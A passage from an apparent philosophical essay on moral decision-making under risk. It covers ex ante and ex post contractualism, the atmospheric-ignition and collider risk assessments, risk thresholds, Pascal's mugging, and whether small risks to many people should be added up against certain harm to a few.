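On this view, we should spare the hostage in the opaque box. In Mass Vaccination, the choice depends on why the risky vaccine fails. The authorities may use it if it fails at random. But if it fails because of a hidden gene, the 1,000 children with that gene are certain to die if they receive it, so the authorities should choose the safe vaccine.

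Steuwer supports the distinction with a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. At an Allied air base in the Pacific, airmen had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Half of them could have survived if the other half had flown one-way missions, with more bombs and too little fuel to return. The airmen rejected the plan, although it would have doubled the number of survivors. People seem to have a particular horror of sending someone to certain death, but the story is weak evidence about risk in general, because the pilots on one-way missions would have known at takeoff that they were going to die.

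The distinction would also be useless if every event were already determined, since all victims would then be doomed. Steuwer replies that chance can exist at the level at which people act. Someone can choose to toss a coin but can't choose the exact force that would make it land heads. Even so, officials often won't know which kind of victim a policy will have. It is also hard to believe that the government should let the wheel kill a Californian to save Bob's leg. Steuwer accepts that it should, even if the wheel would kill ten people, but grants that some larger number of deaths would override Bob's complaint.

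### Named victims and statistical victims

Statistical victims are people whom a policy will foreseeably kill but whom nobody can identify in advance. The ex ante method tends to protect them less than identifiable victims, because it discounts their complaints.

Frick illustrates this with a miner, Gareth, who will die in a collapsed shaft unless his employers spend all their funds on rescuing him. The same money would reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of the 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives in expectation. Gareth has the strongest complaint, because he faces certain death and each of the others faces only a 2-point difference in risk, so the employers should rescue him. Many people would agree, but Suikkanen points out that the comparison between individual complaints stays the same if there are a million other miners, 20,000 more of whom would be expected to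 die if Gareth is rescued.

Frick thinks it would be wrong to rescue Gareth when doing so would lead to such loss of life. He concludes that contractualism covers only part of what makes acts right or wrong, and that the loss of life can outweigh what the employers owe Gareth. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could use the same excuse whenever their own view gives an unwelcome answer. They could say that the safe vaccine is owed to the children who would otherwise die, but that a million paralysed legs are too many to ignore. A theory does not explain much by itself if its defenders appeal to total harm whenever they dislike its answer.

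Public health has a version of the same conflict, between helping those most at risk and saving the greater number. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism fits common intuitions in many such cases, but that it may be impossible to make it fit all of them.

### Fried's objection

Perhaps neither method can work. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that judging risks ex post "proves too much", because almost every useful activity will hurt someone badly enough that they could reject it. Judging them ex ante "proves too little", because people who don't know how they will fare want the principles that give them the best prospects. When risks and benefits are spread evenly, those are roughly the principles that maximise total welfare. Fried concludes that any workable rule about risk must let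 small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

In Mass Vaccination, the ex ante method and the expected-value rule both favour the risky vaccine. The ex post method would rule out that vaccine, but also aviation.

Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, replies that the ex ante method differs from maximising the total when some people can expect to lose. Suppose pollution gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, so that two deaths are likely, but everyone also gains enough from the industry to make the risk worthwhile. Nobody can reasonably object ex ante. He contrasts this with fracking for shale gas near his home. He would bear the risks, but his plot is too small for a gas company to pay for, so he would have grounds to reject the drilling even if it maximised total expected value. Like Hansson, he thinks giving every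 expected loser a veto would go too far, since it would stop even the energy production he relies on.

Fried accepts that some cases have known losers, but thinks they are exceptional when the harm is bodily, because people usually don't know how their own risk differs from the average. Her later chapter, *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, similarly limits ex ante contractualism to a small set of stylised cases. This seems too dismissive, because people who live beside a chemical plant often know that they bear more of the risk than its customers do.

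### Two proposed repairs

Suikkanen proposes keeping the ex post method but letting people object to the risk they lived under as well as the harm they suffered. Suppose Ben would have a paralysed leg under the safe vaccine, and Stephen would die under the risky one. Stephen's death is worse than Ben's paralysis. But Ben was certain to be harmed, whereas Stephen had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so Ben has the stronger complaint about risk. If complaints about risk count for enough, Ben's combined complaint is stronger, and the authorities may choose the risky vaccine.

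Complaints about risk would have to count for a great deal. On Rüger's scale, death is a loss of 10 for a child and a paralysed leg is a loss of 2, so Ben's complaint about risk would have to exceed Stephen's by more than 8. The certainty of losing the use of his leg would have to be over four times as bad for Ben as the loss itself. Suikkanen also says that some version of the view, with the right weight on risk, will match whatever verdicts people find plausible. That protects the view from counterexamples but makes it no help to anyone who doesn't already know which vaccine to choose.

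Another approach is to compensate the victims. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why Jeb should get full compensation if he loses an arm to debris, because they count only his complaint about the risk. If losing an arm calls for $1 million, a one in a million risk of losing it calls for $1, so Jeb would be owed no more than his uninjured neighbours, which Endörfer calls callous. Ex post contractualists can demand compensation for the injury itself. This would weaken the complaints of people like Jeb, so their view need not ban flying. Compensation would do little for the children in Mass Vaccination, since money can't compensate a child who has died.

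### If the vaccine works for everyone or no one

In a variant of this case, the risky vaccine comes from a single batch, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the whole batch is useless. If it is, all million children will die. Otherwise, they will all survive unharmed.

| | Safe vaccine | Risky vaccine, independent failures | Risky vaccine, all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child's chance of death | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
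| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that at least one child dies | 0 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all the children die | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.1% |
| Expected value for each child | 8 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Better than the safe vaccine on expected value? | – | Yes | Yes |
| Better ex ante? | – | Yes | Yes |
| Better ex post? | – | No | Yes |

Only the ex post verdict changes. When the failures were independent, somebody was practically certain to die, so there was no reason to discount the victim's complaint. Now there will probably be no victim, and even ex post contractualists generally discount a complaint when the harm probably won't happen. The complaint against the risky vaccine therefore shrinks from 8 to 0.001 × 8 = 0.008, while the complaint against the safe vaccine is 0.999 × 2, or about 2. So ex post contractualism permits the risky vaccine, which risks a million children's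 lives, even though it would prohibit all air travel.

Steuwer reaches a similar result by adding another case to Otsuka's sequence. The government can release a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Wheel and Guns. But even the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, which is too small to outweigh the loss of Bob's leg. The ex post method could rule out releasing the gas only by adding up 40 million tiny complaints. Steuwer argues that if this is permissible, so is adding up the football fans' complaints and leaving Jones under the electrical equipment.

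Endörfer's account of foreseeable harm also has a problem here. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it, and treats this as equivalent to its being nearly certain that someone will suffer it. But even when the risks are independent, a 1 in *n* chance for each person makes it only about 63% likely that anyone is harmed. The single batch is a stronger counterexample, because each child's risk is 1,000 times higher than 1 in a million, yet there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies.

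The argument from full information also fails here, because a fully informed person would no longer make the same choice whatever they learned. Someone who knew how the batch would turn out would choose the risky vaccine in 999 cases out of 1,000 and the safe one in the other. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve state that their argument implies nothing about cases in which everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. It therefore gives no reason to reject ex ante Pareto in cases of shared catastrophe.

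Some philosophers, such as Victor Tadros, would even prefer the correlated risk. Tadros argues that there is special reason to avoid certain harm. He would rather take a 25% chance of two deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of none than accept exactly one death for sure. By the same reasoning, a small chance of killing everybody would be easier to justify than the near certainty of killing a few people. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies no matter how many others die.

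So none of these methods is stricter than the expected-value rule when everyone shares both the benefits and the danger. On Rüger's figures, all of them would permit the single batch even if it had a 19% chance of killing all million children. Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence concerns a shared gamble of this kind. Anyone who finds 19% appalling could say that a paralysed leg takes away much less than a fifth of the value of a child's life. They could also say that the death of everyone is worse than the sum of the individual losses, perhaps because of the people who would otherwise have lived later. Contractualists can't easily make the second claim, because they count only complaints that individuals can make on their own behalf.

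Comparing complaints one by one can even be laxer than the expected-value rule. Suppose a useless batch would also release a disease that killed the other 8 billion people on Earth, who have nothing to gain from the vaccine. Each of them would have a 0.1% chance of losing a life worth 10, which is a complaint of 0.01. Together they would lose 80 million in expectation, while the children would gain only about 2 million, so the expected-value rule forbids the risky vaccine. But each child has a complaint of 1.99 against the safe vaccine, which is 199 times as strong as any bystander's complaint, so the ex ante method permits a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction to save the children's legs. It would permit this even if only one child needed the vaccine. The ex post method does no better, since it discounts the bystanders' complaints in the same way.

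In the earlier example of a technology deployed across the world, one-by-one comparison was the stricter method because each user stood to gain only about half a day. When a few people stand to gain a lot, the same method gives almost no protection to everyone else. Contractualists could give the bystanders' complaints extra weight because the vaccine would endanger them, but they would need to multiply those complaints by about 200. Otherwise, they would have to let the number of people in danger override the child's complaint, as Steuwer allows when enough lives are at stake. That means adding up risks to different people, which Fried said contractualists would have to do.

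## The Trinity test and particle colliders

Before physicists set off the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, they asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Half a century later, other physicists asked whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. Both groups thought disaster extremely unlikely and went ahead. Nobody knew the odds in either case, unlike in the last example, where the vaccine batch had a known 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone who received it. Anyone who thinks there is a duty not to run such risks has to say how small a chance is acceptable, and how people could tell that a risk is below that level.

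### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might make the air, which is mostly nitrogen, so hot that nitrogen nuclei would react with one another. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and start more reactions, until the whole atmosphere had burned. This could happen only if the reactions produced energy faster than the hot air lost it, mainly by radiation.

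Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared these gains and losses in a report for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst case. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". At extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But only bombs much larger than those then under consideration could heat the air that much, and even then electrons would lose additional energy as light, which would stop the reaction.

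Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They concluded that further work was highly desirable, because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats that ending as evidence that the people in charge of Trinity went ahead without knowing it was safe. He may be right, but the report dates from 1946, and its last sentence doesn't show how confident the physicists were when they considered the problem before the test.

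### Three in a million

Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, discussed the danger in a magazine interview with the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Buck, he had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower.

Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. Konopinski and colleagues gave no probability and no basis for calculating one. In 2000 Kent consulted Hans Bethe, a leading figure at Los Alamos, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Because Compton apparently never corrected Buck, Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and considered three in a million roughly the highest acceptable probability. But the interview was published 14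 years later, so it is weak evidence that anyone applied this limit in 1945.

About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three in a million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. An expected-value rule that counted only people already alive could easily have permitted that risk if the bomb was likely to shorten the war. Comparing complaints one by one would have permitted it too, because someone with 40 years left to live would have lost about an hour in expectation, much less than a soldier could gain from an earlier peace.

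Compton also said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This view fits neither calculation well, unless the end of humanity is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

### Strangelets and the Moon

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, collides gold nuclei. Before it started up in 2000, the main worry was strange matter, a hypothetical material that contains a kind of quark absent from ordinary matter. People feared that the collider would produce a negatively charged strangelet, a small lump of this material, which would absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that no such strangelet could exist or that the collider could not make one.

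They also had an argument from observation. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, causing similar collisions, and the Moon is still there. Two groups used evidence of this kind to put upper limits on the risk. Busza and colleagues, who wrote a safety review for Brookhaven, relied on the Moon's survival. Dar and colleagues, whose panel advised the European laboratory CERN, relied on how often stars explode. Kent multiplied their limits by the 6 billion people then alive:

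| Upper limit for ten years of RHIC | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent stresses that the true risk would be zero if current theory is correct, but he criticises the claim that the limits alone were reassuring enough. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the remark after Kent objected.

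Kent's test is whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was exactly as high as the limit. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and RHIC would never have received approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kent argues that this risk is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, since people are normally averse to risk and losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

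The multiplication is less absurd than de Rújula thought, but it depends on adding up small risks across many people. Each person's risk is tiny, comparable to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a year. Someone with 40 years left would lose an expected 25 seconds of life. If different people's complaints may not be added together, a physicist who would be mildly upset by the collider's cancellation might have a stronger complaint than anyone the collider endangers.

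### Kent's proposed limit

Kent worked out a limit from British rules on nuclear waste, under which a risk above 1 in a million per year of killing about five people was unacceptable. That is 5 expected deaths per million years. To keep to the same figure with 6 billion lives at stake, the yearly chance of catastrophe would have to be no more than

$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 5}{6\times10^{9}}\approx 10^{-15}$$

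Kent thinks the limit should be much lower still, and also considers future generations. If 10 billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, with lifespans of 100 years, destroying the planet would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Including those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a far looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent replies that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. This seems right, because the fact that people already face an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding another.

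A better objection is that Kent's limit ignores the benefits of the research. He partly accepts this, granting that a cost-benefit analysis might show 10⁻¹⁵ to be too strict. But he points out that the case for RHIC had been that the risk was negligible, not that the benefits justified it.

### Black holes and the courts

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN started up in 2008, prompted fears that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes Giddings and Mangano's layered argument that the collider was safe. Established physics implies that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If both arguments failed, any black hole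 able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Two opponents of the collider, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in federal court in Hawaii, where a judge dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, finding no credible threat of harm and noting that the US government did not control CERN. Also in 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint because the complainant had not coherently explained how the disaster could happen. None of these courts decided how large a risk to the planet would be acceptable.

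Judges would have had little evidence to use if they had tried to assess the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A chance that small would be safe to ignore, but the reasoning behind such a figure is far more likely than 10⁻⁴⁰ to contain a mistake.

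### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues put this point in a formula. Let r be the chance of catastrophe that a safety report gives, which holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let f be the chance that the argument is flawed, and c the chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is

$$p=(1-f)\,r+f\,c$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

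$$p=0.999\times10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx 1.001\times10^{-6}$$

The chance is now just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Their most relevant example is Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test designed at Los Alamos, the same laboratory that had ruled out igniting the atmosphere. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

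The RHIC safety case had a flaw as well. If collisions could destroy planets, nobody would be left on the destroyed ones, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was still very low, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

It doesn't follow that the colliders were dangerous. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), which sets out Kent's criticisms of the RHIC reports at length, adds that the flaws do not imply a high probability of disaster. The least well-supported number in the example is the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC nobody has much idea what this number should be. It could be much lower, since most mistakes in a calculation about black holes would leave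 the Earth as safe as before.

Independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, because all of them would have to fail together, so the layered case for the LHC is stronger than a single argument would be. But even the layered case can hardly meet Kent's limit. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the whole safety case is flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 1 in a trillion to keep the total under 10⁻¹⁵, and no one could show that it is. In practice, Kent's limit would probably forbid any experiment for which someone can describe a plausible route to disaster.

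### Thresholds and the two skiers

The same difficulty arises for any theory on which some duty outweighs any amount of ordinary good. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks whether such a theory should forbid an act that has only some probability of violating the duty. If any probability is too much, the duty forbids almost everything, which is the problem of paralysis again. If the duty applies only when the violation is certain, it almost never applies. The remaining option is a risk threshold, a probability above which the duty forbids the act whatever its benefits.

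Frank Jackson and Michael Smith attacked thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier. The sniper accepts a theory that requires killing murderers to protect their victims, but absolutely forbids killing anyone who threatens others by accident. Suppose there is a 4% chance that each skier is innocent, independently of the other, and the threshold is 5%. The sniper may shoot the first skier, and may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

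$$1-0.96^2=7.84\%$$

so it seems that the sniper may not shoot both. One could reply that each shot counts separately. But then two bullets would be permissible, while a single bullet that killed both skiers would be forbidden, which is absurd.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that a threshold should apply to each person's risk separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that, on their view, the chance of wronging at least one person doesn't matter. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, so the sniper may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

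That deals with the skiers, and it suits the idea that duties are owed to individuals. Huemer raises two objections. One is that the same problem returns when two risky acts threaten the same person. The other concerns Joe, a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it cost:

- **Shoot the enemy leader's brother**, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
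- **Bomb a building with 500 people inside.** There is a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that they are all combatants.
- **Destroy one of ten cities**, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants.

If the threshold is 10% per person, Joe may not shoot the brother, but he may bomb the building or destroy a city.

Huemer's first objection is especially damaging here, because experiments that could end all life all put the same people at risk. He allows that the objection may seem less troubling, since separate risks to the same person are rarer than risks to different people. But a threshold of 1 in a million per person would permit a thousand experiments that each had a risk just below that, and together they would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The second objection also applies, because a per-person threshold ignores how many people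 would die together, as it did with the chemical in the river.

A threshold could instead cover a whole series of acts. Huemer thinks this fails for criminal trials, since juries would need stronger and stronger proof of guilt as other juries used up the permitted risk of convicting the innocent. It is more plausible for dangerous experiments, which are few and take years to plan, so an authority could set a total permitted risk and divide it among them. Risk also accumulates when companies release one risky AI model after another. But the total would be as hard to justify as the thresholds of threshold deontology.

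### Weighing duties by their probability

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar proposes that people who believe in duties should discount them in proportion to probability, as expected-value calculations do with outcomes, instead of using a threshold. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 100 people. A 4% chance of killing one is then as bad as failing to save 4, and each shot saves 10, so the sniper may fire. Two shots are as bad as failing to save 8 people, but they save 20, so the sniper may fire both. The same is true of one bullet that hits both skiers.

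This is a better answer to Jackson and Smith than a threshold for each person. It also avoids Lazar's objection that thresholds depend on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore any possibility less than 1% likely. A change in the weather may be more likely than that, but the firefighter could divide it into many specific changes of wind and temperature, each below 1%, and ignore them all.

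The duty is then no longer absolute, because a large enough benefit will outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one attempt to avoid this, which is to cap the benefits. Suppose saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but one may run up to a 10% risk of doing so to save enough lives. But the skiers' problem returns. If two acts each carry a 6% risk, each counts as −60, which a benefit close to 100 could justify, but together they count as −120, which is more than any benefit could justify.

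Lazar's method also doesn't settle whether to add up small risks to many people, which is the hardest question about colliders. At Dar and colleagues' upper limit, RHIC would violate a duty to each of 6 billion people with a probability of 1 in 50 million. If the discounted duties are added up, they equal the duty not to kill 120 people, and only an enormous benefit could justify the experiment. If they aren't, each counts for almost nothing. Lazar is wary of letting many small benefits outweigh a large harm to a few people, but a duty against catastrophic risk depends on adding up many small risks.

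### Ignoring very small chances

Another option is to ignore any probability below some tiny limit. *How to Model Lexical Priority*, by Martin Smith (2025; not Jackson's co-author), shows that the verdict then depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Suppose people may ignore risks below 1 in 5 million, and someone wants to cure a friend's headache with a pill from a pile of 10 million. If one pill is poisoned, the risk of death is 1 in 10 million, so they may ignore it. If ten are poisoned, the risk is 1 in a million, which is above the limit. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate possibility, each has a probability of only 1 in 10 million and may be ignored. The same is true of each harmless pill, so there is nothing left to base a decision on.

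Smith's remedy is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough rather than improbable enough, much as he proposed for rights against risk. A collider that destroyed the Earth would be highly abnormal by the standards of accepted physics. But accepted physics itself might be mistaken, so its abnormality seems a poor reason to ignore the danger.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, suggests rounding the expected violation of a duty rather than the probabilities. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing one person would round to zero, while the same chance of killing 6 billion would remain 120 expected deaths. To stop people splitting one killing into many small risks, Barrington would round down less for those who had already imposed some. This fits the collider case better than ignoring small probabilities does, because it accounts for how many people are in danger, but that means it too relies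 on adding up risks to different people.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

The expected-value rule needs no threshold and handles the skiers, but it has a problem with very small chances of enormous losses. Häggström would not object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, which he thinks is less than the chance of starting a global catastrophe by crossing the street. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths is practically zero. But Bostrom has estimated that there could be 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, and vastly more if humanity settles other galaxies. On some of his larger estimates, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives, so someone who applied the rule literally could not cross the street.

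Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes it as the worry that if tiny probabilities matter, a principle of caution will prohibit almost anything once the claimed disaster is big enough. An upper limit on how bad an outcome can be would prevent this, but making a loss near the limit much larger would then hardly matter. The theory could therefore imply that someone already facing such a loss should take reckless gambles. It could also require rejecting an option that gives everyone better prospects.

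Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry about their own argument, that it would forbid even dropping a pencil. No one knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause that disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for the expected-value rule, which treats harm from acting and harm from refraining alike. It works less well for someone who thinks the duty not to endanger people is stricter than the duty to protect them, because for that person the two risks don't have equal weight.

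The risks do not clearly cancel out for colliders either, since someone has described how a collider might destroy the Earth. But Kent points out that the research might also lead to a discovery with enormous benefits for future people, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. If the expected-value rule counts the possible loss of 10¹⁷ future lives against running the collider, it must also count the chance of saving that many in its favour. The result then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can measure either.

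## A donation to prevent catastrophe or to save lives now

Bomb tests and colliders may create dangers. People can also spend money on reducing existing dangers, but the same money could help somebody else. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can afford one of two donations. He can pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it. Or he can fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a 1 in a million chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill them all, and his donation would halve that chance.

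Each inhabitant's chance of dying would then fall by 1 in 2 million. Over 100 million people, that saves 50 lives in expectation, so the expected-value rule favours the research. Curran argues that anyone who refuses to add up different people's claims must treat the ten patients.

Arthur's choice is a small version of a much larger one. Longtermists think that improving the distant future is often the best thing people can do today, because so many people may live in it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose figures Curran cites, consider a quadrillion future people a reasonable minimum estimate. If a donation reduced each person's chance of an early death by 1 in a trillion, it would save 1,000 lives in expectation. Curran thinks the gain for each future person will nearly always be tiny, because nobody can predict with much confidence how an act will affect people so far in the future.

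### Comparing the claims

Ex ante, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much the donation would improve that person's prospects. A patient stands to gain almost a whole life, while an inhabitant with 40 years left stands to gain one two-millionth of that time, or about ten and a half minutes. If Arthur compares their claims one by one, every patient has a stronger claim than any inhabitant, and would even if the country had a quadrillion inhabitants.

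Longtermists could object that some real dangers are much greater than 1 in a million. Curran replies that the claims are weak because donors can reduce even a great danger only very slightly. She allows for exceptions, such as money left in trust, which might reach future people reliably.

Judging ex post looks more promising for longtermists. If the inhabitants' risks were independent, about 100 of them would die if Arthur funded the treatment and about 50 if he funded the research. He could then justify the research by the 50 or so people it would save. But the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. Arthur instead faces 100 million claims to be saved from death, and he must discount each to one two-millionth of its full strength.

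| | Treatment | Research, independent risks | Research, shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People helped | 10 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Fall in each person's chance of death | Almost 100% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Expected lives saved | Almost 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of saving anyone | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 in 2 million |
| Strongest claim ex ante | Almost a whole life | 1 two-millionth of a life | 1 two-millionth of a life |
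| Strongest claim ex post | Almost a whole life | Almost a whole life | 1 two-millionth of a life |

Curran thinks the difference between the last two columns matters because it changes what Arthur could say to the patients. If the risks were independent, he could tell them that he was letting them die because about 50 other people would otherwise die. But with a shared catastrophe, he would be letting them die even though he was almost certain that nobody else was going to die.

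### Donald and the volcano

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran acknowledges that the same reasoning seems to count against ordinary disaster prevention. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in the city below it. A government can pay either for engineering work that would protect them or for an expensive treatment that would save a man called Donald. The engineering work would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But each resident's claim is only about 1/2,000 as strong as Donald's, and the residents would all die together. Both methods therefore favour Donald, even though governments seem obliged to protect cities.

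Curran answers that contractualists can judge a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of a single project. Some volcano will erupt eventually, so a government that protects enough cities can expect to save somebody. If 1,400 cities each faced a separate risk of this size, the chance of at least one eruption would be just over 50%.

This makes the verdict depend on how people group their decisions. The same difficulty arose when the state of California could not release a chemical that each small county could. The engineering work does the same for the residents whether or not it belongs to a programme. The answer also doesn't help the ex ante method, because no resident gains more than 0.05%. Longtermists could use the same answer by treating Arthur's donation as part of a worldwide programme against pandemics, asteroids and dangerous AI. If that programme removed enough risk in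 total, it could also be expected to save somebody.

### Which claims may be added up

Someone who accepts limited aggregation might hope to add up the inhabitants' claims. Alex Voorhoeve's version, the best known, allows this only for claims that are relevant to the strongest competing claim. A claim to avoid a headache is never relevant to a claim to avoid death. But if we can either save one person from death or save ten others from quadriplegia, the ten claims are relevant and may together outweigh the one.

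Voorhoeve explains this by arguing that people may give their own lives extra weight, but only to a limited degree. A person may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so they may not press their claim to avoid the headache against the stranger's claim to be saved. Curran turns this into a test, under which a claim is relevant only if its holder would be allowed to avoid the smaller harm by letting the other person suffer the greater one.

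Curran applies the test to a man called Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He can't see any traffic, but there is a tiny chance that a car will appear and kill him as he crosses. Most people think he must cross. She concludes that a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a near-certain death, so Arthur may not add up the inhabitants' claims.

The weakest step in her argument seems to be that the test considers only one sacrifice at a time. Harry's sacrifice is small, and a child will probably live because of it. But if saving ten patients required 100 million people each to run a 1 in 2 million risk, 50 of them would be expected to die. Each person might have to accept the risk if nobody else had to, but it doesn't follow that they must all accept it. The two sides disagree about whether that total is too high.

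Arthur could also decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. All the claims would then be claims to be saved from death, so he could add them up, and the total would favor the research. Curran objects that this raises the problem of Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, again. Convenience is not relevant when compared with an undiscounted death, so this procedure would forbid a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, however small the chance of a plane falling there.

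A commenter on Rethink Priorities' essay suggests treating all chances of death as relevant to one another, whatever their size. Combined with the ordinary procedure for convenience, this would permit both the flight path and the research. It is probably the best fix available, but it gives the same result as the expected-value rule whenever lives are at stake on both sides, which is where the two views were supposed to differ.

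Any line between relevant and irrelevant claims also looks arbitrary. The same commenter says that the pleasure of an ice cream is surely relevant to losing one second of life. If it is relevant to losing some number of seconds, one more second should hardly change that. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that ice creams are relevant to losing a whole life. The line might fall where a loss ruins something important, such as a person's hope of marrying, although the commenter notes that such hopes also vary in strength.

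### Mary and the missiles

Rethink Priorities relied on the ex ante method to favour helping the poor, such as by funding the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Several commenters doubted that the method supports even this. One imagined a woman called Mary, who will die unless 330 million Americans each pay about $3 for her treatment. The same money might buy 330 million nets, which would save about 990,000 lives if each net reduced one person's chance of dying by 0.3%. The commenter thinks 0.3% is too high for an average net, but even a tenth of that would mean 99,000 lives. The ex ante method still favours saving Mary, because no one who receives a net has a claim nearly as strong as hers.

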